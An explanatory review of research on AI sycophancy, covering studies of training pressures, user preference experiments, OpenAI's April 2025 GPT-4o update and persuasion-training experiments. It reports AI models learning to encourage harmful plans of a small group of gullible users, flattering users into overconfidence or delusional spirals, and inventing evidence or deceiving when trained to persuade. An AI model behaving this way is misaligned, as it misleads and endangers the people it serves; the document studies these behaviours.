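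The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users susceptible in this way. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice, which was the best way to win approval from both groups. Harmful behaviour also increased in other models the team trained, which had up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

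No real people took part, and the researchers decided in advance how susceptible users would react. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn if such users exist and the model can recognise them, but not how many such users there are.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) supports part of this finding. The researchers trained 11 models in versions of three of the settings, with half the users susceptible. Some models again learned to exploit those users. Larger models did so less when acting as therapists, but more when giving general advice or discussing politics. Further tests suggested that the therapist role made larger models more careful, but that larger models were also better at recognising from people's writing who wanted validation.

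Eshuijs and colleagues also used a different training method, which mostly reinforced answers that a model already gave fairly often. Williams and colleagues selected the highest-scoring conversations from a large batch, so even a rare harmful answer could spread. Eshuijs and colleagues did not repeat the test in which only 2 percent of users were susceptible, so the evidence for that result still comes from the original study.

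### Warmth, memory and long conversations

An assistant can also flatter because its developers want it to be kind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Their own experiment suggests one way this could happen. Developers often have an AI judge score answers against written criteria. When the researchers asked a model to write criteria for supportiveness, some of its criteria rewarded agreeing with users' views and penalised challenging them.

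Researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause flattery. For each one, they trained a small model on criteria that favoured the value and another on criteria that favoured its opposite. The models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 40 percent of the time on average, compared with 37 percent for those trained to favour the opposites. Twenty values picked at random had no consistent effect. Asking for kindness therefore seems to cause flattery mainly when the criteria define kindness as agreement, and even then the effect in this experiment was modest.

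Information about the user can have a larger effect, without any further training. The same team gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose by seven points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

Long conversations had a smaller effect, which depended on their content. A long conversation that revealed a user's background and tastes raised inappropriate agreement by about two points, even when the conversation was taken from a different user. An equally long series of questions about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points, so length alone is probably not the cause. Repeated pressure may be a cause, since Yao and colleagues cite several studies in which models gave up more correct answers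 as users kept objecting.

Because the users were invented, these figures do not show how often memory causes flattery in practice. But like pretraining text and badly written criteria, memory could make an assistant flatter people even if a charity with no competitors ran it. Flattery in a commercial product is therefore not enough to show that competition caused it.

### Preachers and reward models

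A reward model learns from many ratings at once, each attached to a particular answer, so it can pick up a preference of 55 to 45. A preacher who relies on attendance would probably miss a preference that small. He may need years to learn what people like, and if a family stops coming, he may never know whether they disliked a sermon or moved away.

A preacher, like an assistant, can flatter without intending to, by repeating the sermons that went well while believing every word. Berger thought tradition would slow changes in what churches taught. The training penalty for departing from an assistant's starting behaviour has a similar effect, although developers choose how strong to make it.

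Users are more like a congregation than paid raters are, because users have to live with the advice. But everyone in a church hears the same sermon, so a preacher who wants to encourage a gullible member must do it in front of the sceptical ones. An assistant answers each user separately, so the chatbot that singled out 2 percent of its users gave the other 98 percent no reason to complain.

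## Whether users choose flattering assistants, and what flattery does to them

People say they want AI to be truthful. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which truthfulness came up more often than any other value. But people do not always choose what they say they want, and paid raters mostly judge answers to questions other people asked. Researchers have therefore begun asking users to talk to assistants and then rate them or choose between them.

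In some experiments people clearly preferred the flattering assistant, but in others extra flattery did not make the assistant more appealing. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers compared flattery with.

### Taking the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often assistants approve of what users have done or plan to do. They tested 11 models, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, meaning a gap of 49 percentage points rather than a relative difference.

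The models affirmed the user in about 87 percent of 3,027 requests for personal advice, while human replies did so in 39 percent, a gap of 48 points. The models also sided with the poster in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. When users described harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, the models affirmed them 47 percent of the time. The 48-point gap and the rates of 51 and 47 percent average about 49.

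The percentages for the advice requests and the harmful or dishonest acts leave out the majority of replies, which took no clear position. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that, for the advice requests, 12 percent of all human replies explicitly affirmed the user, compared with an average of 25 percent for the models. Two of the 11 models were roughly level with people. The human replies came from popular Reddit comments and advice columnists, who may be blunter than a friend would be.

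Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns. All participants used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been, how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things, and how likely they were to use the assistant again for similar questions.

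After the live conversations, participants whose assistant had taken their side felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger among participants who only read a reply. This group also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and about half of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

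People also liked the assistant that took their side. They rated its answers 9 to 15 percent higher for quality, trusted it 6 to 9 percent more, and rated their likelihood of returning 13 percent higher. In their own words, they described it as objective or unbiased about as often as others described the critical assistant that way. This fits Williams's argument that people who supply comforting reasons have to look impartial.

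The main weakness of these experiments is that they didn't compare the flattering assistant with a neutral one. In the live conversations, the researchers told the other assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", although they had deliberately chosen conflicts in which either party might have a point. The result shows that people prefer an assistant that defends them to one that condemns them, but not that they would prefer it to a fair one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral comparison and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

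A later study suggests that part of the effect came from the condemnation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 1,099 people about conflicts and compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one. After one conversation, the flattered participants did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than the neutral group did. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, so both findings can be right. But a critical assistant may make people more contrite than they would otherwise be, which alone would create a difference between criticised and flattered participants.

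In a study by the same team, 500 participants described a personal problem and had a short conversation about it with each of three unlabelled assistants. One affirmed their views, another presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the third challenged them. When asked which assistant they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent picked the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

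Models tend to validate users by default, so the researchers ran the neutral assistant's replies through a second step that removed any validating language. Participants in this experiment were therefore choosing between an assistant that validated them more than usual and one that validated them less than usual.

### More flattery than usual

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 participants each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest savings and how large a tax bill would be. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They made some decisions alone, some after chatting for about three minutes with an assistant much like ChatGPT, and some after chatting with a more flattering version of it, which the researchers had told to help participants feel confident in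 their initial leaning.

Even the ordinary assistant was sycophantic. About 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more flattering version. Conlon and Schwardmann expected that if sycophancy affected people's choices, it would push those leaning in opposite directions further apart. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 percent predicted that it would.

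Talking to the ordinary assistant brought people's choices closer together. Without a chat, participants leaning toward a higher number chose, on average, 1.03 standard deviations more than those leaning toward a lower one. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary.) After a chat with the ordinary assistant, people leaning high chose 0.11 less and people leaning low chose 0.10 more, which narrowed the gap by about 0.22, or a fifth. The more flattering version left the gap almost as wide as it was without a chat.

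This is probably because an assistant can lean toward the user's view and still mention something the user had overlooked. A person who already favours saving most of her money has probably thought of the reasons to save, so one good reason to spend may affect her more than several arguments she already accepts. Moving toward the middle isn't always an improvement, but on questions with a correct answer, people also made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary assistant. The more flattering version raised people's confidence in their answers more and reduced their errors less, though the difference in errors was not always statistically clear.

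After each chat, participants rated the assistant and said whether they wanted the same one for a later conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for about one participant in a hundred, which gave everyone some reason to answer honestly. About 65 percent of answers favoured keeping the same assistant. Extra flattery lowered this share by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. It also lowered ratings of usefulness by 0.07 points and of enjoyment by 0.03 points on five-point scales. Participants evidently noticed other differences between assistants, because using a newer model, GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o, raised the share who wanted the same assistant again by more than five percentage points.

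Naveed and Fain compared an ordinary assistant with more and less flattering ones, using four versions of one small OpenAI model. They told an accuracy-first version to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument. They told two flattering versions, one mild and one extreme, to support the user. The fourth version had no special instructions.

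The researchers asked each version factual questions, then had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer. After this pressure, the accuracy-first version was correct on 81.9 percent of questions, the ordinary version on 59.6 percent, the mildly flattering version on 44.7 percent, and the extremely flattering version on 8.7 percent. All four did about equally well on questions where the user didn't push back, so the instructions had changed how easily the model gave in rather than its factual knowledge.

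In the first user study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. Those who used the accuracy-first assistant rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 among those who used the ordinary one. They also trusted their assistant less and found it less respectful. Neither flattering version did significantly better than the ordinary assistant on any of these measures. People still exchanged about as many messages with the accuracy-first assistant as with the others.

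In the second study, 198 new participants wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four assistants. People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to a draft on average, while those who used the others added seven to nine, but the finished emails were about equally good. The task, which included complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones, may have been too easy to reveal a difference, or the frank feedback may have been no more useful than the polite kind.

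### Whether approval peaks near today's level

Put side by side, the experiments form a pattern.

| Study | Assistants compared | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Flattering and condemning | Flattering |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering, neutral without validation, and challenging | Flattering (54.6%) |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary and accuracy-first | Ordinary |
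| Naveed and Fain | Flattering and ordinary | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Flattering and ordinary | Ordinary, by a very small margin |

Users objected when an assistant validated them much less than ordinary assistants do, but did not reward one that validated them more. This is consistent with approval rising with flattery up to some level and then leveling off or falling, and with today's assistants already being near that level. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that existing models may be close to users' "bliss point". If so, a company would lose approval by making its assistant much less validating, but would gain nothing by making it more flattering.

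Trends across models are consistent with this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has not clearly risen since 2024. Even if the slight upward trend is real, models would take about ten years to become as flattering as the more flattering version in the experiment. Companies would produce this pattern if they had already found the most popular level of flattery, but also if they were holding back for other reasons, such as fear of bad publicity. The test also covers only first replies about economic decisions, so it would not detect whether models had become quicker to give in when a user objects.

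The evidence that approval falls beyond the peak is weaker. The best of it is the 1.5-point drop in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which could be chance. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people for each version of the assistant, too few to detect a small gain from flattery. Satisfaction with their ordinary assistant was also 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for a higher score.

How much satisfaction a company would lose by reducing flattery depends on the shape of the approval curve below its peak. Switching from the ordinary assistant to the accuracy-first one lowered satisfaction by 0.64 points, after adjusting for differences between participants. If approval falls with the square of the distance from its peak, as the harm from mistakes grew in the earlier example about optimism, going a quarter of the way would lower satisfaction by only a sixteenth as much, or 0.04 points.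 If approval falls in a straight line, the loss would be 0.16 points. The experiments compared assistants that were too far apart to show which is closer to the truth, so a moderate cut in flattery might barely lower satisfaction.

An average can also hide large differences between users. In the three-way choice, 45 percent of people preferred an assistant that did not flatter them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) found a similar split in 3,600 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and more than 140,000 comments on them. Many users were irritated by compliments on routine questions. Some tested for flattery, for example by proposing a bad business idea to see whether the assistant would praise it. Others, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, looked for affirmation and found it helpful. People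 who post about flattery are not typical users, so the study shows that tastes vary but not how common each one is.

The peak probably varies with the subject too. Someone who wants help with a tax bill has little reason to want agreement, but someone who has quarrelled with her sister may want it badly. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that flattery could do more harm on questions about people's identity or self-esteem. A better test would offer at least five levels of validation, some above and some below the ordinary one, on both kinds of question, and let people keep their chosen assistant for several weeks.

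### Warmth without agreement

An assistant can be friendly and still tell someone that he is wrong. If users dislike accurate assistants only because they sound cold, companies could keep the warmth and drop the undeserved agreement without putting users off. That wouldn't work if users dislike the disagreement itself.

Naveed and Fain cannot settle this, because their instructions changed both the assistants' tone and how much they agreed with people. They told the accuracy-first assistant to remain respectful, but people still found it less respectful than the others. The assistant may have phrased its objections badly, or people may feel less respected whenever someone disagrees with them.

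In one experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues separated the effect of tone from the effect of agreement. Half the replies that sided with the reader were warm and informal and half were neutral and machine-like, and the same was true of the replies that found fault. Whose side the reply took mattered, but its tone made no clear difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise. After the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, tone also had no clear effect on how people rated the quality of the reply or whether they would return. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three of their assistants the same instructions on tone, and most people still chose the affirming one.

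In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the share of an assistant's arguments that supported the user also predicted its effect on people's choices better than how flattering its language was. An assistant that dropped phrases like "great question" but still chose its arguments to suit the user would probably have much the same influence.

According to Noshin and colleagues, experiments by Sun and Wang found that people trusted an agreeable assistant less when it was also very friendly, because the combination seemed insincere. Conlon and Schwardmann report that, in the same research, agreement without flattery increased trust. If this holds more widely, agreement would be most persuasive when an assistant expresses it in a sober tone.

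However, people may not always be able to tell support from agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separately measures how much uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement people perceive in a chatbot. In one test, participants rated chatbots designed to be low in sycophancy at 2.39 for uncritical agreement in conversations about moral questions and 3.04 in personal conversations. The chatbots may have agreed more in the personal conversations, or participants may have mistaken sympathy for agreement.

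None of these experiments shows directly whether people want false answers. Quarrels have no verifiably correct answer, and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks. A trial registered for May 2026, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, comes closer to a direct test. Its participants answer multiple-choice questions, see an AI's response to most of them, bet on whether it is correct and give it a star rating. Some learn the right answers earlier than others. If people want the truth but are bad at recognising it, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, they should find agreement with their mistakes much less appealing once they know the right answers. The change should be smaller if they want agreement for its own sake.

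### Certainty

Flattery may change people's certainty more readily than their opinions. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) had people discuss polarised political issues with AI. According to Naveed and Fain, people's attitudes became more extreme and more certain after sycophantic conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann add that ordinary models had no effect on attitudes, while models explicitly instructed to flatter or challenge people sometimes did. The study is therefore better evidence of what a more flattering assistant could do than of what current ones do.

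Naveed and Fain's experiment with policy discussions suggests something similar. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37 percent of discussions, with no clear difference between the four assistants. But their confidence fell in 14 percent of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and in only 4 percent of those with the ordinary one. This difference became less certain once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. If the difference is real, it would mean that ordinary assistants seldom give people a reason to doubt themselves, which is different from making them more extreme.

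Unearned certainty does the most damage when it stops someone from looking further. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied this with 557 people who tried to discover a hidden rule. The task comes from the psychologist Peter Wason, who found in 1960 that people tend to test examples that fit their first guess and rarely try ones that could prove it wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann read the 2026 results as evidence that using AI may strengthen this habit. The man with the food truck faces a similar risk if his assistant helps him list reasons 200 meals a day is realistic but never suggests counting the customers at a rival truck.

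### Three weeks of conversations

Most of these effects were measured in a single session, but Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some participants talked 12 times to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant about subjects such as friendships, careers and sleep, while a comparison group had no conversations. The researchers chose situations in which the participant might be about to do something unwise, so that flattery could do harm.

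At the end of the study, people with the flattering assistant were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others. They also came closer to treating the assistant as an alternative to friends and family for advice. Participants with the neutral assistant felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for those with the flattering one.

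The researchers think that when an assistant understands people without any effort on their part, they hold their friends to a higher standard. An earlier experiment by the same team, with 592 people, supports this. After one conversation with a flattering assistant, people expected that getting a friend, relative or partner to understand the same problem would take more effort. They also felt less need to discuss it further, so they might miss hearing a friend disagree.

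The effects were small, and the team measured many outcomes besides satisfaction with social life, which makes a chance result more likely. They found no clear effect on intellectual humility or on whether people thought themselves better than average. Three weeks is a short time, and a difference of 0.19 points could grow over several years of use or disappear as the novelty wears off.

### How agreement can feed on itself

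A chatbot's repeated agreement could lead even a perfectly logical person to a false belief. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show this with a simulated user who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory says she should. They wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe, after weeks of talking to a chatbot, that he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, though this does not show how common they are among users.

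Suppose a vaccine is safe, but a woman is unsure whether it is. In each round she tells the assistant what she thinks. If she believes there is a 60 percent chance that the vaccine is dangerous, she says it is dangerous 60 percent of the time. The assistant has two new pieces of evidence and passes on one of them. Each piece has a 2/5 chance of being alarming even though the vaccine is safe, and the chance would be 3/5 if the vaccine were dangerous.

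She starts at 50 percent, and happens to say that she is worried. The assistant replies with an alarming report. She assumes that it picked the report at random, so her new belief that the vaccine is dangerous is

(0.5 × 3/5) / (0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 2/5) = 0.6

Her reasoning is correct, given what she assumes about the assistant. But she is now more likely to voice a worry in the next round, which makes a flattering assistant more likely to send another alarming report. A second one would make her 69 percent sure. Once she has received 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones, she is over 99 percent sure, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral.

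The next table uses the same numbers to show how likely the next report is to be alarming with three kinds of assistant. The impartial one passes on a piece of evidence at random. The other two always try to agree with her, but one is allowed to invent evidence and the other must choose between its two true reports.

| Alarming reports minus reassuring ones | Her belief that the vaccine is dangerous | Next report alarming: impartial | Flattering, may invent | Flattering, true reports only |
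|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 77% | 53% |
| 6 | 92% | 40% | 92% | 60% |
| 12 | 99% | 40% | 99% | 64% |

With an impartial assistant, reassuring reports are always more likely than alarming ones, so the reports usually bring her back to the truth. The truthful flatterer starts out no worse. But when she says she is worried, it can find an alarming report 64 percent of the time, because only one of the two reports has to be alarming. When she says she feels safe, it sends an alarming report only if both are alarming, which happens 16 percent of the time. Although every report is true, once she has received three more alarming reports than reassuring ones, the next is more likely than not to push her further from the truth.

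Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of flattery. When the assistant flattered in every reply and could invent evidence, half the conversations ended in a catastrophic spiral. An assistant that flattered in only a tenth of its replies still produced more spirals than an impartial one. Restricting the assistant to true reports reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them.

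Warning the user also helped but did not solve the problem. A user who knew that the assistant might be flattering her soon recognised constant flattery and stopped learning from the assistant. She was more vulnerable to an assistant that flattered her half the time or less, because it was sometimes informative, which gave her reason to listen. Flattery that relied on selected truths was harder for her to detect than flattery that relied on invented claims. Torres also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but he kept spiralling.

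The simulated woman has no motivated beliefs, yet she comes to believe something frightening, that the vaccine is dangerous. Sycophancy leads her away from comfort here because the assistant goes along with whatever she says. The model also leaves out most of what protects real people. She never asks her doctor, reads a newspaper or gets bored, and she starts with no knowledge of vaccines. The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require a foolish or unstable user, but we can't use it to predict how many people will have one.

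It is also compatible with the finding that ordinary assistants make people's choices more similar. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had a few minutes to discuss a new problem, and the assistant usually told them something they did not know. In the simulation, the truthful flatterer is on average as informative as an impartial assistant in the first round, and becomes misleading only as the user's beliefs shift. An assistant could therefore improve most people's decisions about unfamiliar matters and still harm someone who returns to the same worry every night.

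### Whether flattery raises the demand for more

Iannaccone's theory of religious capital describes how using something can increase demand for it. People who attend a church learn its hymns, rituals and teachings and make friends there. This knowledge and these friendships are their religious capital, and the more they have, the more they get out of each service. Attending this year therefore makes attending next year more attractive. Much of this capital would be useless in a very different church, so it also discourages people from switching.

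Something similar may happen with assistants. In the three-week study, participants felt increasingly understood by the assistant, and this feeling grew faster with the flattering one. The researchers erased the assistant's record after every conversation, so the change must have been in the users, who might have learnt how to talk to it or become more comfortable confiding in it. An assistant that remembers its users could add to this effect.

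But participants' ratings of how good they felt after a conversation did not rise in the same way, and the study did not measure whether they wanted more flattery at the end than at the beginning. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary assistant narrowed the differences between people's choices more among frequent AI users than among occasional users. This would be surprising if regular use made people more susceptible to flattery, although people who use AI often may differ in other ways.

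Religious capital, which includes friendships, also makes the service itself more rewarding. The three-week study suggests that a flattering assistant might keep its users partly by making the alternatives seem worse. A churchgoer who makes friends in the congregation has more people who might tell him that his food-truck budget is unrealistic, while a user who comes to find his friends tiresome compared with his assistant has fewer people to tell him so.

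If regular use of a flattering assistant makes people want more validation, the level of flattery they like best will rise, and a level that wins no extra approval today could become popular later. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a frank or a flattering assistant for several months, then letting them adjust how much it agrees with them. If the people who had the flattering assistant chose a higher setting than the others, flattery would be creating some of the demand for it.

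## How competition among AI companies shapes answers

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. The decision was controversial within the company, which had previously judged its work mainly by whether its demonstrations impressed people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported this in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees. By April 2025, they report, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

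### How users' reactions reach the next model

AI companies train models directly on some user reactions. ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, on the answers they preferred. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that early versions with a lot of this training did not do much better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did bring people back. In a copy of the story posted by Low (2025), someone who worked on the model calls the rise in daily users "a 'wow' bump".

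Users' reactions also affect which version of a model a company releases. OpenAI builds many candidates for each update and tests them for ability and safety. It then runs an A/B test, giving the best few to small groups of users and comparing how people respond to each.

Releasing the version that users return to most can make an assistant more flattering even if training never rewards flattery. In a hypothetical example, a company builds five candidates for each update and releases the one with the highest return rate. The candidates differ by chance in how often they praise a bad plan, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and return rates correlate weakly with flattery (0.3). On average, the highest of five return rates is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the released version praises bad plans about 0.7 points more often than the average candidate (0.3 × 1.16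 × 2). If the company builds each update on the last released version, ten updates add about seven points, though few people would notice the change from any single update. If users returned less often to flattering versions, the same procedure would make the assistant less flattering.

Public leaderboards add outside pressure. In December 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company should be at the top of LM Arena, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Voters on the site, formerly called Chatbot Arena, tended to favour answers that agreed with users' mistaken moral claims.

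An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". But in a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but even then, a rise in use does not show that people are better off.

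### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

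The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests. In the A/B test, a version that staff called HH performed best. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH by hand and thought it felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's own published rules for the model said the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". The company therefore had only a few testers' impressions to weigh against favourable figures, and it released HH.

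Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the release.

HH reached all users by Friday, April 25, and complaints began at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". OpenAI says that besides praising people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

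HH's success in the A/B test seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that extra flattery did not make people more likely to keep an assistant. But people may have come back for other ways HH differed from earlier versions. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they are not a fair sample. A compliment may also seem sincere until people see everyone else getting it. Users in the A/B test saw only their own conversations, but after the release they could compare the praise they got with the praise others got, such as for soggy cereal.

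### Pressure in both directions

OpenAI's rollback removed only part of the flattery. The company went back to a version from late March, known as GG, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG had been in use for about a month without enough outcry to make OpenAI withdraw it. Public anger may therefore stop a sudden jump in flattery but not a gradual rise.

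The ChatGPT version known as GG remained the default through the spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show how many crises would have happened anyway.

In August OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users called it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI also let people choose a personality for the chatbot, such as candid or friendly.

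Google released a strong new model, Gemini 3, in November, and Altman responded with a "code red" memo, AP reported. In it, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to a Journal story carried by Magzter. That method had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, though the Journal reports that Altman thought the company had dealt with its worst effects.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. At the time, 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, about 100,000 people by the estimate in Fortune (2026). Some of them protested. One wrote that every model can say "I love you", but "only GPT-4o made me feel it". The 0.1 percent figure probably understates how many people liked the model, since many users keep the default model.

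OpenAI lost goodwill in April 2025 when its model flattered people too much, and again in August when GPT-5 flattered them less. This fits the idea that approval peaks somewhere near the level of flattery in ordinary assistants. People immediately mocked HH, the April version, in public, which embarrassed OpenAI into acting within three days. Disappointment with GPT-5 also showed up in the usage figures that OpenAI's managers watched, so it could influence their decisions for months.

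### Training models to win an audience

One company's history cannot show how much of the flattery came from competition. El and Zou (2025) studied competitive pressure directly in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. They wrote two versions of each, and an AI model playing 20 characters chose between them. The researchers then trained each model on the winning versions and, in one variant, also on the characters' comments.

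The next table shows the results for that variant. If the trained model were no better than the original, it would win 50 percent of their contests.

| Task | Model | Contests won by trained model | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
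| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest relative rise was 189 percent, for Qwen on social media, or about three more false posts in every hundred. Llama, however, won more readers while making fewer false claims.

The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing results from different training runs, a 6.3 percent gain in sales and a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. In the run that produced that sales gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7 percent.

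Many of the false claims were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The campaign statements also became more populist. One statement originally called its candidate a defender of the Constitution, but in the trained model's version he opposed "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. Hume described preachers attacking rival sects in much the same way.

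Simulated customers can judge only the text, but a real buyer can inspect the watch case and return it. The results also depend on how researchers simulate the audience. When El and Zou described the characters by traits such as age and income instead of life stories, the trained models still won more often and still became more populist. But false claims in the election task no longer rose on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. This shows that the gain in appeal carries over to people, but not that the false claims caused it.

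A later experiment found a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models play the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each model had a fixed list of evidence, so inventions were easy to identify, and it earned a substantial reward only for moving a simulated juror toward conviction. When the juror began 10 percent sure of guilt, training raised the smaller model's average shift in the juror's belief from 49 to 86 percentage points. The models went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six. They also invented more when persuading someone to view a house or improve their energy levels, although they had not trained on those tasks.

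Logical arguments also tended to accompany larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward did not favour them over invented claims. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own inventions as false. A model can therefore mislead people without any sign that it recognises its claims as false.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a short run of 50 training steps moved the rate of deception by only two points in either direction, which could be chance. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studied AI agents that bid against each other for work. In bidding over several turns, strong models of one type won 80 percent of the time when their instructions did not mention deception. When the instructions allowed it, they deceived more but won only 66 percent of the time, so too much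 deception can apparently lose an agent work.

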